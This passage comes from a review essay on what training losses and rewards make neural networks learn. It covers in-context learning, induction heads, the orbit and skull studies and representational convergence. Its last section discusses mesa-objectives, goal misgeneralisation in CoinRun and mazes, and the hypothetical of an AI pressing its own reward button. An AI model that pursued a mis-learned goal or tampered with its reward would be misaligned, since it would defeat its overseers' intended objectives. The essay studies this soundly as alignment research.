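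They also knew which predictors to look for, because earlier researchers had described both for linear regression. One of the study's opening questions is why a network that fails to memorise learns the true process behind the tasks and not some other simple rule. The formula can't answer this, because it only divides the outputs between those two predictors. It also leaves out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well.

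In three of the classification maps, networks trained on few items memorised them much more readily than the formula implied, because its measure of complexity, compressed file size, was about the same for the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five for these maps, which largely solved the problem. Copying a label from the prompt may well be harder for a transformer than the short program for it suggests. But they made this correction after seeing the results, and it shows that compressed file size may be a poor measure of how easily a transformer learns something.

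They also fitted and checked the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. In the formula, the weight p depends on training and not on the prompt. The generalising predictor makes the new urn's sequence of 60 red balls in 100 draws about 8,500 times as probable as the memorising predictor does. A learner that also applied Bayes' rule to the prompt would therefore switch to generalising, even if training had left it favouring memorising by 7 to 1. With a fixed p, it would still give the memorising predictor a weight of 88%. The two versions differ much less on familiar urns, so prompts from new tasks would be a better test.

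Researchers dispute whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes a test based on martingales, sequences whose expected next value equals the present one. A Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more item. A mixture with fixed weights fails this test slightly. At the crossover in the urn example, its current prediction is 64% and the average of its next ones is 63.8%. Wurgaft and colleagues claim only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias towards simplicity and slow learning from data.

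These conditions do much of the explaining. Without the complexity term, the log odds would be positive from the first step whenever the memorising predictor had the lower loss, and the formula would never predict that a network generalises first. The study is thus strong evidence that loss and simplicity together can account for behaviour, and equally strong evidence that the loss alone can't. (Freedom to choose such conditions also invites the charge that any behaviour can be made to look optimal.)

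### Measuring complexity in the network

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had already explained transience by a trade-off between loss and complexity, but they measured complexity in the trained network. Their transformers had 2.65 million weights and learned linear regression. Those trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, but those trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached the generalising predictor first. Those trained on 362 tasks or more went to the generalising predictor and stayed there.

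Their explanation uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights produce the same function. Consider a small region of possible weights around a solution. A Bayesian learner gives the region a high probability if the solution has a low loss, but also if many of the nearby weights do almost as well. The theory expresses this through the region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its total probability before normalising:

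free energy = n × loss + λ × log n + smaller terms

Here n is the number of training examples and λ is the local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses. It is low when the weights have a lot of room to vary without raising the loss. A Bayesian learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy, so if we ignore the smaller terms,

log odds of memorising = n × (difference in loss) − (difference in λ) × log n

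This resembles Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, but here the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the penalty grows too. The two formulas can give quite different crossovers. With invented differences of 0.01 in loss and 10 in λ, the crossover comes after about 9,100 examples. Doubling the λ difference moves it to about 19,800, a little more than twice as many, whereas doubling the complexity term in the earlier example quadrupled the number of examples needed.

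Carroll and colleagues tested what their formula implies about the two solutions, but did not use it to predict actual training times, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. To estimate λ for a trained network, they sampled weights close to the final ones and measured how much the loss rose on average. As expected, λ was larger in networks that had memorised more tasks, and it passed the value for generalising networks at about the number of tasks where transience began. Above 32 tasks, λ stopped rising, although there was more to memorise. They suggest that these networks may have only partly matched the memorising predictor.

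This measure depends on what the transformer's own weights can do, so it avoids the problem with compressed files. But it requires trained examples of both solutions, so it can't replace the compressed files in a formula for predicting outputs.

Both formulas imply that a network will always memorise eventually if memorising has a lower loss, yet the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues mention limited capacity and insufficient training as possible reasons but leave the question open. Wurgaft and colleagues favour a version of the insufficient-training explanation. In their networks trained on 256 and 512 regression tasks, the outputs moved closer to both predictors during training but approached the memorising one faster, so much longer training might have led to memorising. The formula from singular learning theory also applies only when training moves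 towards greater complexity. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it would need to include the smaller terms to cover grokking, where complexity falls.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are a leading candidate explanation for how transformers learn from a prompt. They are a type of attention head, a part of a transformer that retrieves information from earlier positions in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieves the word that came after it. If a passage contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head makes "sat" more probable. This takes two layers. A head in the first layer records the preceding word at each position, and the induction head in the second layer finds positions where the recorded word matches the current one.

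*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying, in both small and large models. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), the first evidence came from models with one to three layers. Induction heads formed just as the models became better at using earlier text to predict later words, and removing the heads weakened this ability. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports similar effects in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Disabling a few induction heads reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, close to chance, and left the models with little benefit from examples in the prompt on language tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context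 Learning?* compares induction heads with another candidate, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task.

Induction heads do not by themselves explain why networks later stop generalising, so Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also traced the circuits for memorising. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. To find a circuit, they replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed.

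Networks that generalised well used an induction head to find earlier occurrences of the current state and count which states followed. Networks that memorised well used a different circuit, which combined information about pairs of neighbouring states from across the sequence, identified which training chain the sequence came from, and retrieved that chain's stored probabilities.

Gibson and colleagues explain the transitions with two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the memorising circuit forms before the induction head does, so the network never generalises well. Between the two, the network first generalises and later memorises. Above the second, they suggest, it generalises indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many chains. As the number of chains approaches the second threshold, the generalising period lengthens roughly as 1/(distance to the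 threshold)². If that threshold were 1,000 chains, going from 800 to 900 would make the period about four times as long.

In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the crossover time can be very long but is finite as long as memorising has a lower loss. A limit on storage would also explain why wider networks memorise more, which the formula represents only as a smaller β. Experimenters could test the two accounts by training networks just above the proposed threshold for far longer than the crossover time the formula predicts. If the networks still generalised, that would be strong evidence against the formula.

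Mechanistic theories can also predict when generalising begins, which the formula does not cover. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should quadruple that time.

But induction heads can't be the general reason for transience. Wurgaft and colleagues' one-layer transformers for the balls and urns task never learned induction heads, yet they still generalised before they memorised. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) also reports the same order for linear regression, balls and urns, and Markov chains. Because the pattern recurs across different mechanisms, an explanation that doesn't depend on any one of them has an advantage.

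### Generalising as unfinished memorising

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a rival explanation that uses neither circuits nor program length. Turnbull and Simon studied kernel machines, which predict the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity measure is fixed in advance, so a kernel machine cannot develop new internal features, let alone an induction head. It still generalised on linear regression and later memorised as the experimenters gave it more data.

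Turnbull and Simon explain this by treating the generalising solution as a partly learned version of the memorising one. They write the memorising predictor as a sum of terms, where a term's degree is how many of the prompt's numbers it multiplies together. The kernel machines learn low-degree terms first, starting with the average of the training tasks. They then learn terms of degree three, which multiply an earlier input, its output and the new input. A sum of these products is already a rough version of ridge regression, so at this stage the machines do well on new tasks. Higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull the predictions towards the nearest training task.

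Their theory predicts the error at each amount of data without fitting curves to the training results, as Wurgaft and colleagues had to do. Its predictions closely matched experiments on up to 50,000 examples in a small case with 16 tasks. However, the theory describes kernel machines, and the evidence for transformers is less direct. When Turnbull and Simon removed the finer statistical details of the training tasks but kept the number of tasks the same, the transformers memorised much later. They conclude that the tasks' resemblance to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution matters, rather than the number of tasks.

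This is hard to explain if we measure complexity by the size of a stored table. If the number of tasks stays the same, the table should compress to about the same size, so the delay would have to come from a smaller difference between the two predictors' losses. We could test this by calculating both losses on the altered tasks and checking whether the difference shrinks enough to explain the delay.

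### From small transformers to language models

In all these experiments, the researchers could write down the ideal predictors because they had designed the tasks. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) applied a similar formula to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They showed the model up to 128 examples answered as a particular personality, such as a narcissist, would answer them, then asked it whether it would say certain statements. In the formula, the log odds that the model will adopt the personality start from an initial value and grow with N^(1 − α), where N is now the number of examples in the prompt rather than the number of training steps.

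Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They predicted that steering would raise or lower the initial log odds without changing how evidence accumulates, so the model would need fewer or more examples before its answers changed. For steering strengths they had left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. They also tested two other models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

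The result supports a Bayesian description of how a language model responds to its prompt, and the steering provides evidence beyond a fit to observed behaviour. The experiments do not test whether the model's methods arose from a trade-off between loss and complexity during training, because the model's weights were fixed throughout. To test that, researchers would need copies of a language model saved at many stages of training, and a memorising and a generalising predictor for some task that occurs in ordinary text. They might start with translation or arithmetic, but they would first have to find out which examples of these tasks the training data contain.

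## Low loss without the expected internal model: planetary orbits and generated images

The formula for in-context learning describes what a network outputs, but not how it computes those outputs. Accurate outputs alone may not show that a network has learned the process that produced the data, although people often conclude that they do. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets from their elliptical orbits, but could not explain why the orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to many other problems. For a single planet orbiting the sun, both methods give the same positions, so a loss that measures only errors in position does not distinguish a network that uses Kepler's method from one that uses Newton's.

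### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens (the units a transformer reads and predicts). Each sequence lists the positions of up to ten planets and their sun at regular intervals. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network predicted the next position the way a language model predicts the next word. For solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

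Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force, which means that they continued its training on the new task. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When a simpler model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions found Newton's law every time.

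The strange formulas are evidence that the predictions were far from Newton's law, but hardly evidence that the network was computing cosines, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers. The orbits also may not contain enough information to determine the force. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so no network could work out a planet's mass from its path, yet the force depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The search then returned m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

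### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that should be easy to learn for a network that already represents Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. For orbits, it has these steps:

1. The experimenters specify the state, which is the information that matters according to the theory. In Newtonian mechanics it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
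2. They make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different linear function of the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each dataset.
4. They give all the copies the same new inputs and record the outputs.
5. For many pairs of inputs, they measure how similar the outputs are. They compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that learns the same functions but receives the true state.

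A network can fit 100 examples in many ways, so its outputs on new inputs indicate which inputs it treats as alike. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different Newtonian states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar states. If they had generalised from the Newtonian state, each copy would have given nearly the same output for two orbits in nearly the same state.

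Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on a much simpler world, a line of five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays, choosing at random among the possible moves. The first score measures whether the copies give the same answer to move sequences that end at the same position. The second measures whether they give different answers to sequences that end at different positions. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose top prediction was always a possible move scored only 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

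The top prediction of the transformer trained on the board game Othello was a legal move about 90% of the time, but the model was worse than an untrained transformer at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84. The two scored about the same for treating identical boards alike (0.70 and 0.71). Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer better at using the board to learn new tasks.

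The loss explains much of this. At positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line, the walker moves left, moves right or stays, each with probability one-third, so the ideal minimiser makes the same prediction at all three and needs a different one only at the two ends. To predict correctly at the ends, the network must keep track of earlier moves, but the loss does not require it to do so in a form that later training can use.

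Vafa and colleagues tested this idea on the line and the Othello board. In all five kinds of network tested, the copies gave more similar answers for different states when those states allowed the same next moves. When the experimenters fine-tuned a network to output the Othello board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the right set of legal moves. These networks had learned roughly the distinctions that the training task rewarded. Expecting a network to learn the whole board, or Newton's law, requires the extra assumption that training finds the most general description of the data.

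### Which set-ups lead to Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes to the orbit experiment that would lead to a Newtonian solution, and found that the 7,000 bins were one obstacle. A transformer starts training with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined Vafa and colleagues' network with linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86 (1 would be perfect), and points within each quarter of a circular orbit were badly scrambled. A network with such a poor map of positions could hardly compute 1/r² accurately. In a simpler test with sine waves, their fitted scaling law implies that using ten times as many bins requires about 14 times as much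 data for a map of the same quality.

Using fewer bins or giving the network the coordinates themselves avoids the problem. But with plain coordinates, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, and the resulting networks predicted orbits better than the ones with bins. However, a precise representation of force appeared only when they also reduced the context length, which is the number of past positions the network receives as input.

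They chose a context of two because Newton's law determines the next position from the current and previous ones. For a short time step Δt, approximately,

next = 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³

where M is the sun's mass and the sun is at the origin. On a circular orbit with radius 1, GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2, suppose the current position is (1, 0) and the previous one was (0.980, −0.199). The formula gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

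Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse:

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented force almost perfectly when it had a short context, as a Newtonian solution would, and the ellipse almost perfectly when it had a long context, as Kepler's method would.

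The networks with long contexts also predicted better, so reducing the prediction error further would have led away from the Newtonian solution. This is probably because many past positions help to average out noise. With only two positions, the expression 2 × current − previous turns an independent error of 0.1 in each into an error of about 0.22. The Newtonian solution appeared because the experimenters withheld earlier positions that would have improved the predictions. Kepler's method was still possible with a short context, since two exact positions determine the whole ellipse if the sun's mass is known, but it is an indirect way to calculate the next position.

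It is unclear whether the same method would work on Vafa and colleagues' data. Liu and colleagues used the same solar mass for every orbit, whereas in the earlier study it varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of our sun. When the mass varies, two positions are not enough to determine how strongly the sun pulls, and the network needs at least a third. The linear probes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Rearranging the formula gives each component of the force as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe can therefore recover the force from a network that predicts the next position accurately and still holds its two inputs, however it arrived at the prediction. The inductive bias probe would be a stricter test of these networks.

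### Two networks that draw the same skull

A gap between the training task and the new one might still explain the failure in the orbit studies. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs are effectively identical on every possible input. Each network draws a single picture of a skull, taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as input and outputting the pixel's colour.

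One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to make the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

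Plotting a neuron's activity at every pixel produces an image, and these images show how each network builds up its output. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network has irregular patterns in its hidden layers and no clear symmetry until the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network produces the two similar halves of the skull by separate means, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

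The difference matters when the weights change. Varying one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it usually produced a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples printed in the paper, but they also published the full set. They considered whether the trained network has an orderly structure that isn't visible in individual neurons. This is unlikely, because changing many weights at once in random directions showed the same contrast between the two networks.

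For the skull, the loss does not determine the network's internal organisation, even when it determines the output everywhere. The comparison does not show that gradient descent is responsible for the difference in organisation. The evolved network grew from a small one, and its ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them produced a skull. Visitors also tended to pursue pictures that led to other interesting pictures, so they may have been selecting networks whose weights had useful effects. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm was given a finished picture as its target and produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

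Kumar and colleagues expect networks like the trained one to learn new things less easily, because small changes to the weights destroy regularities that the new task needs. This is plausible, but gradient descent, unlike changing weights by hand, changes all the weights together in a direction that suits the new task, so it might avoid the distortions. Shared symmetry could even hinder learning if the new picture were lopsided. Vafa and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Among their Othello networks, those that scored better on the inductive bias probe also did better when fine-tuned on new questions about the board, such as which player has more pieces.

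Large language models may have the same problem, but this is still conjecture. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 has separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic. However, the cipher experiments suggest that a single mechanism sensitive to the probability of the text could make the same errors. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from its answers whether it has one general method or just covers more cases. They also leave open whether more data would unify such mechanisms.

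If the loss is the problem, one remedy is to change it. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a loss term that favours regular internal patterns like those in Picbreeder networks, so that training would explicitly reward internal organisation.

### The case for tasks that leave few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that a demanding task can explain the internal form of any system that performs it. They compare this to evolution, where fins emerged in several separate animal lineages and the demands of swimming explain why those fins resemble each other.

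Under their contravariance principle, a harder task has a smaller set of solutions. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, which makes the solutions to A a subset of the solutions to B. Almost any network can learn to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. Far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories, which requires telling similar objects apart and recognising the same object from different angles. If a brain and a network can both sort the photographs, they are more likely to do it in similar ways.

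The evidence comes from networks trained to name the objects in photographs. Neuroscientists recorded neurons' responses at several stages of the primate visual system, from V1, which responds to edges, through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. They tried to predict these responses from the activity in a network's layers. The networks were not trained on any brain data, yet they predicted the responses as well as or better than models fitted directly to the neurons. Untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to a different brain area and even neurons from other brain areas all predicted less well.

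Cao and Yamins argue that this would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the networks and the brain had something important in common, because there are vastly more ways to get such complex responses wrong than right. The networks that predicted best came from computer-vision researchers who were trying to win image-recognition contests and mostly knew little about neuroscience. Evolution and engineering had reached similar solutions independently, and the task is the obvious thing they share.

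The untrained networks did worse, which is strong evidence that the task shapes the internal form, but how much it does so is harder to say. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) notes that in comparisons with brains, a fit with many adjustable numbers can make the similarity look greater than it is. A network can also predict a brain's responses well while computing them differently.

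The contravariance principle is true by definition, as Cao and Yamins point out, but it concerns only the size of the set of solutions. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 possible networks solve an easy task and only five of those solve a hard one. The five could still differ from each other as much as any five of the 400. Small transformers that add perfectly, for example, can use different algorithms. To conclude that the solutions are similar, we also need evidence that they lie close together, which the brain data are meant to provide. Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has a unique solution, and they accept that some features of brains may be accidents of history that no task would explain.

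### Whether large models converge

If harder tasks leave fewer solutions, large models trained on large, varied datasets should grow more alike. Huh and others proposed in 2024 that they do, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, because the models would be approaching a single representation of reality. According to *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), another 2024 study, by Hosseini and others, found similar evidence and linked convergence between networks to how well they predict brain responses.

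For each of 1,024 captioned images, Huh and others found the ten most similar images according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* and got an overlap of 13.5% for one pair of models, compared with about 1% by chance. But when they searched among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap fell to 0.8%, though it persisted between two models of the same type.

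The overlap falls so much because a larger collection makes the test much stricter. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items, but less than 0.0001% of 15 million. In the small collection, both models might match a car with any other car because there is nothing closer. In the large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. An overlap of 0.8% is still far above chance, and the agreement was stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% in every collection. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that agreement improves with more capable language models but levels off for recent ones.

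Gröger and colleagues also found that some measures, which compare the overall arrangement of items in two models, give higher scores to wider networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because they have more layers that could match well by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both biases by shuffling the pairs of images and captions, repeating the whole comparison and using the result as the zero point. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared. The models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are. Because Gröger and colleagues used small collections, Koepke and colleagues interpret this remaining match as the same coarse similarity that they found themselves.

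Even a perfect match on such a test would not rule out fractured internals. The two skull networks give effectively the same colour for every pixel, so each pixel would have the same neighbours in both output layers. A researcher who included the output layers and reported only the best match would conclude that the networks were alike.

### How far the constraints narrow the solutions

The two sides can agree about most of these results but differ over how much the task, data and architecture together narrow the set of solutions. The answer probably varies from case to case. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity appear reliably between independently trained models.

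By Cao and Yamins' standard, the orbit task is easy, because a network can succeed by continuing an ellipse. Three bodies of similar mass that all attract each other generally do not follow ellipses, so Kepler's method would fail. If the contravariance principle is a good guide to what networks learn, networks trained on such systems should be more alike than those trained on single planets, and should score better on the inductive bias probe for Newtonian mechanics.

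For the skull, Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, with an extra input that selects which skull to draw. The architecture should stay the same so that only the task becomes harder. If symmetry moved into the early layers as the number of skulls grew, the task would be determining more of the network's internal form. If the loss stayed low while the patchwork grew, training would be producing new ways to fit the data without capturing what the skulls have in common.

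## Reward and the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement

A network that takes actions can also do well in training in more than one way, and the difference may not appear until its surroundings change. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment such as a video game, and a scoring program assigns a number, the reward, to what happens. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. Engineers use this method when they can score a result but cannot specify the right action at every step. Raising the average reward lowers its negative, which serves as the loss.

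One of the simplest algorithms, REINFORCE, changes the weights after an action by

η × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose an agent has a single weight, θ, and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 this is 50%. If the agent moves right and earns a reward of 10, and η is 0.1, then θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of moving right rises to 62%. With a reward of zero, nothing would change. The reward determines the size of the update, but the agent does not need to receive it as an input. An agent that plays a game from images alone never does.

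An agent produces its own training data by acting, unlike a network that learns from a fixed collection of text. If the agent never tries some action, no update can reflect the reward the action would have earned.

### What training selects and what an agent pursues

Successful training selects behaviour that earned reward, but this does not show that the agent tries to get reward, just as training a network to minimise a loss does not show that the network pursues low loss. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. People designed bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap does not search for ways to do this. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score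 well on an objective represented inside it.

A trained network may itself be an optimiser, searching for actions that score well on some objective, or it may only follow rules of thumb. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a learned optimiser's objective the "mesa-objective" and points out that it can differ from the training objective. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that pursues doors therefore earns the same reward as one that pursues red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent goes to the doors and the second to the red objects. The reward no longer affects an agent's actions once training is over, so only what the network has learned can determine where it goes.

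Behaviour alone cannot establish that an agent has a learned objective in this sense, because the definition concerns the agent's internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, behavioural objective, for whatever an agent's actions appear to pursue. Any object has at least a trivial behavioural objective, as a bottle cap does in perfectly achieving the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

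### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with the game CoinRun resembles the red-door example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

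Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but uses them for the wrong goal.

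An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

In the original training levels, going to the coin and going right earn the same reward, so the reward cannot explain why the agents learned to go right rather than to the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that are easier to learn, for example those that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. This is a claim about inductive bias, and they leave open which goals agents are most likely to learn.

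The agents' behaviour changed when the two goals earned different rewards in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. If an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time, its average reward in training is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.55 = 9.91, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. So a difference of less than 1% in average reward can change which goal an agent learns.

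Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. In a maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the top right corner even after training in which the cheese they were supposed to find could be some distance from it. An agent that goes to the corner first and then looks for the cheese would lose little reward in this training, as would one that runs right first and then looks for the coin. The reward therefore hardly favours either way of generalising, and agents generalised differently in the two games.

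Other tests by Langosco and colleagues separated different pairs of goals:

- They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

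In the second test, the learned goal, collecting keys, already differed from the rewarded event during training. Collecting a key earned no reward by itself, but the agent had to do it before it could earn one.

The experimenters also looked at how the CoinRun agent estimated its future reward. Their training algorithm, PPO, uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor that followed this estimate would have stopped there or come back, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different things,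 and neither had learned to value the coin.

It is still debatable whether "moving right" is a goal or only a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose testing this by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal and if it were following an arbitrary fixed rule. They constructed paths in a 20 × 20 grid and calculated a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed for those that led straight to the goal's old position, and about 7% for those that mostly wandered at random. However, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they state that their experiments do not demonstrate optimisation inside the network. CoinRun is good evidence that the reward does not determine the behavioural objective, but it does not show that the agent had a learned objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

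### Turner's argument

The CoinRun agent pursued neither the coin nor reward for its own sake. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents in general will probably not have reward as their main aim. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI system whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that led it to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the system later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, since thoughts about the button did not produce its earlier rewards. In his view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and does not specify what is good.

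Turner disputes the objection that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward should produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, so by the same reasoning people should have this as their aim, but most don't. Training also selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek the goal or red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

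Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner doubts that these theorems apply to real agents. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until even a distant reward affects the choice of the next action. If human learning had this guarantee, he writes, people could not avoid becoming drug addicts. Real agents do not try every action, and someone who never tries a drug is not reinforced for taking it.

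Turner's conclusion is more limited than the title suggests, since he expects capable agents to care about reward to some degree, but less than about other things. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that the basic point was already in that paper, and that whether to call reward an "objective" is a matter of terminology.

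### Replies to Turner

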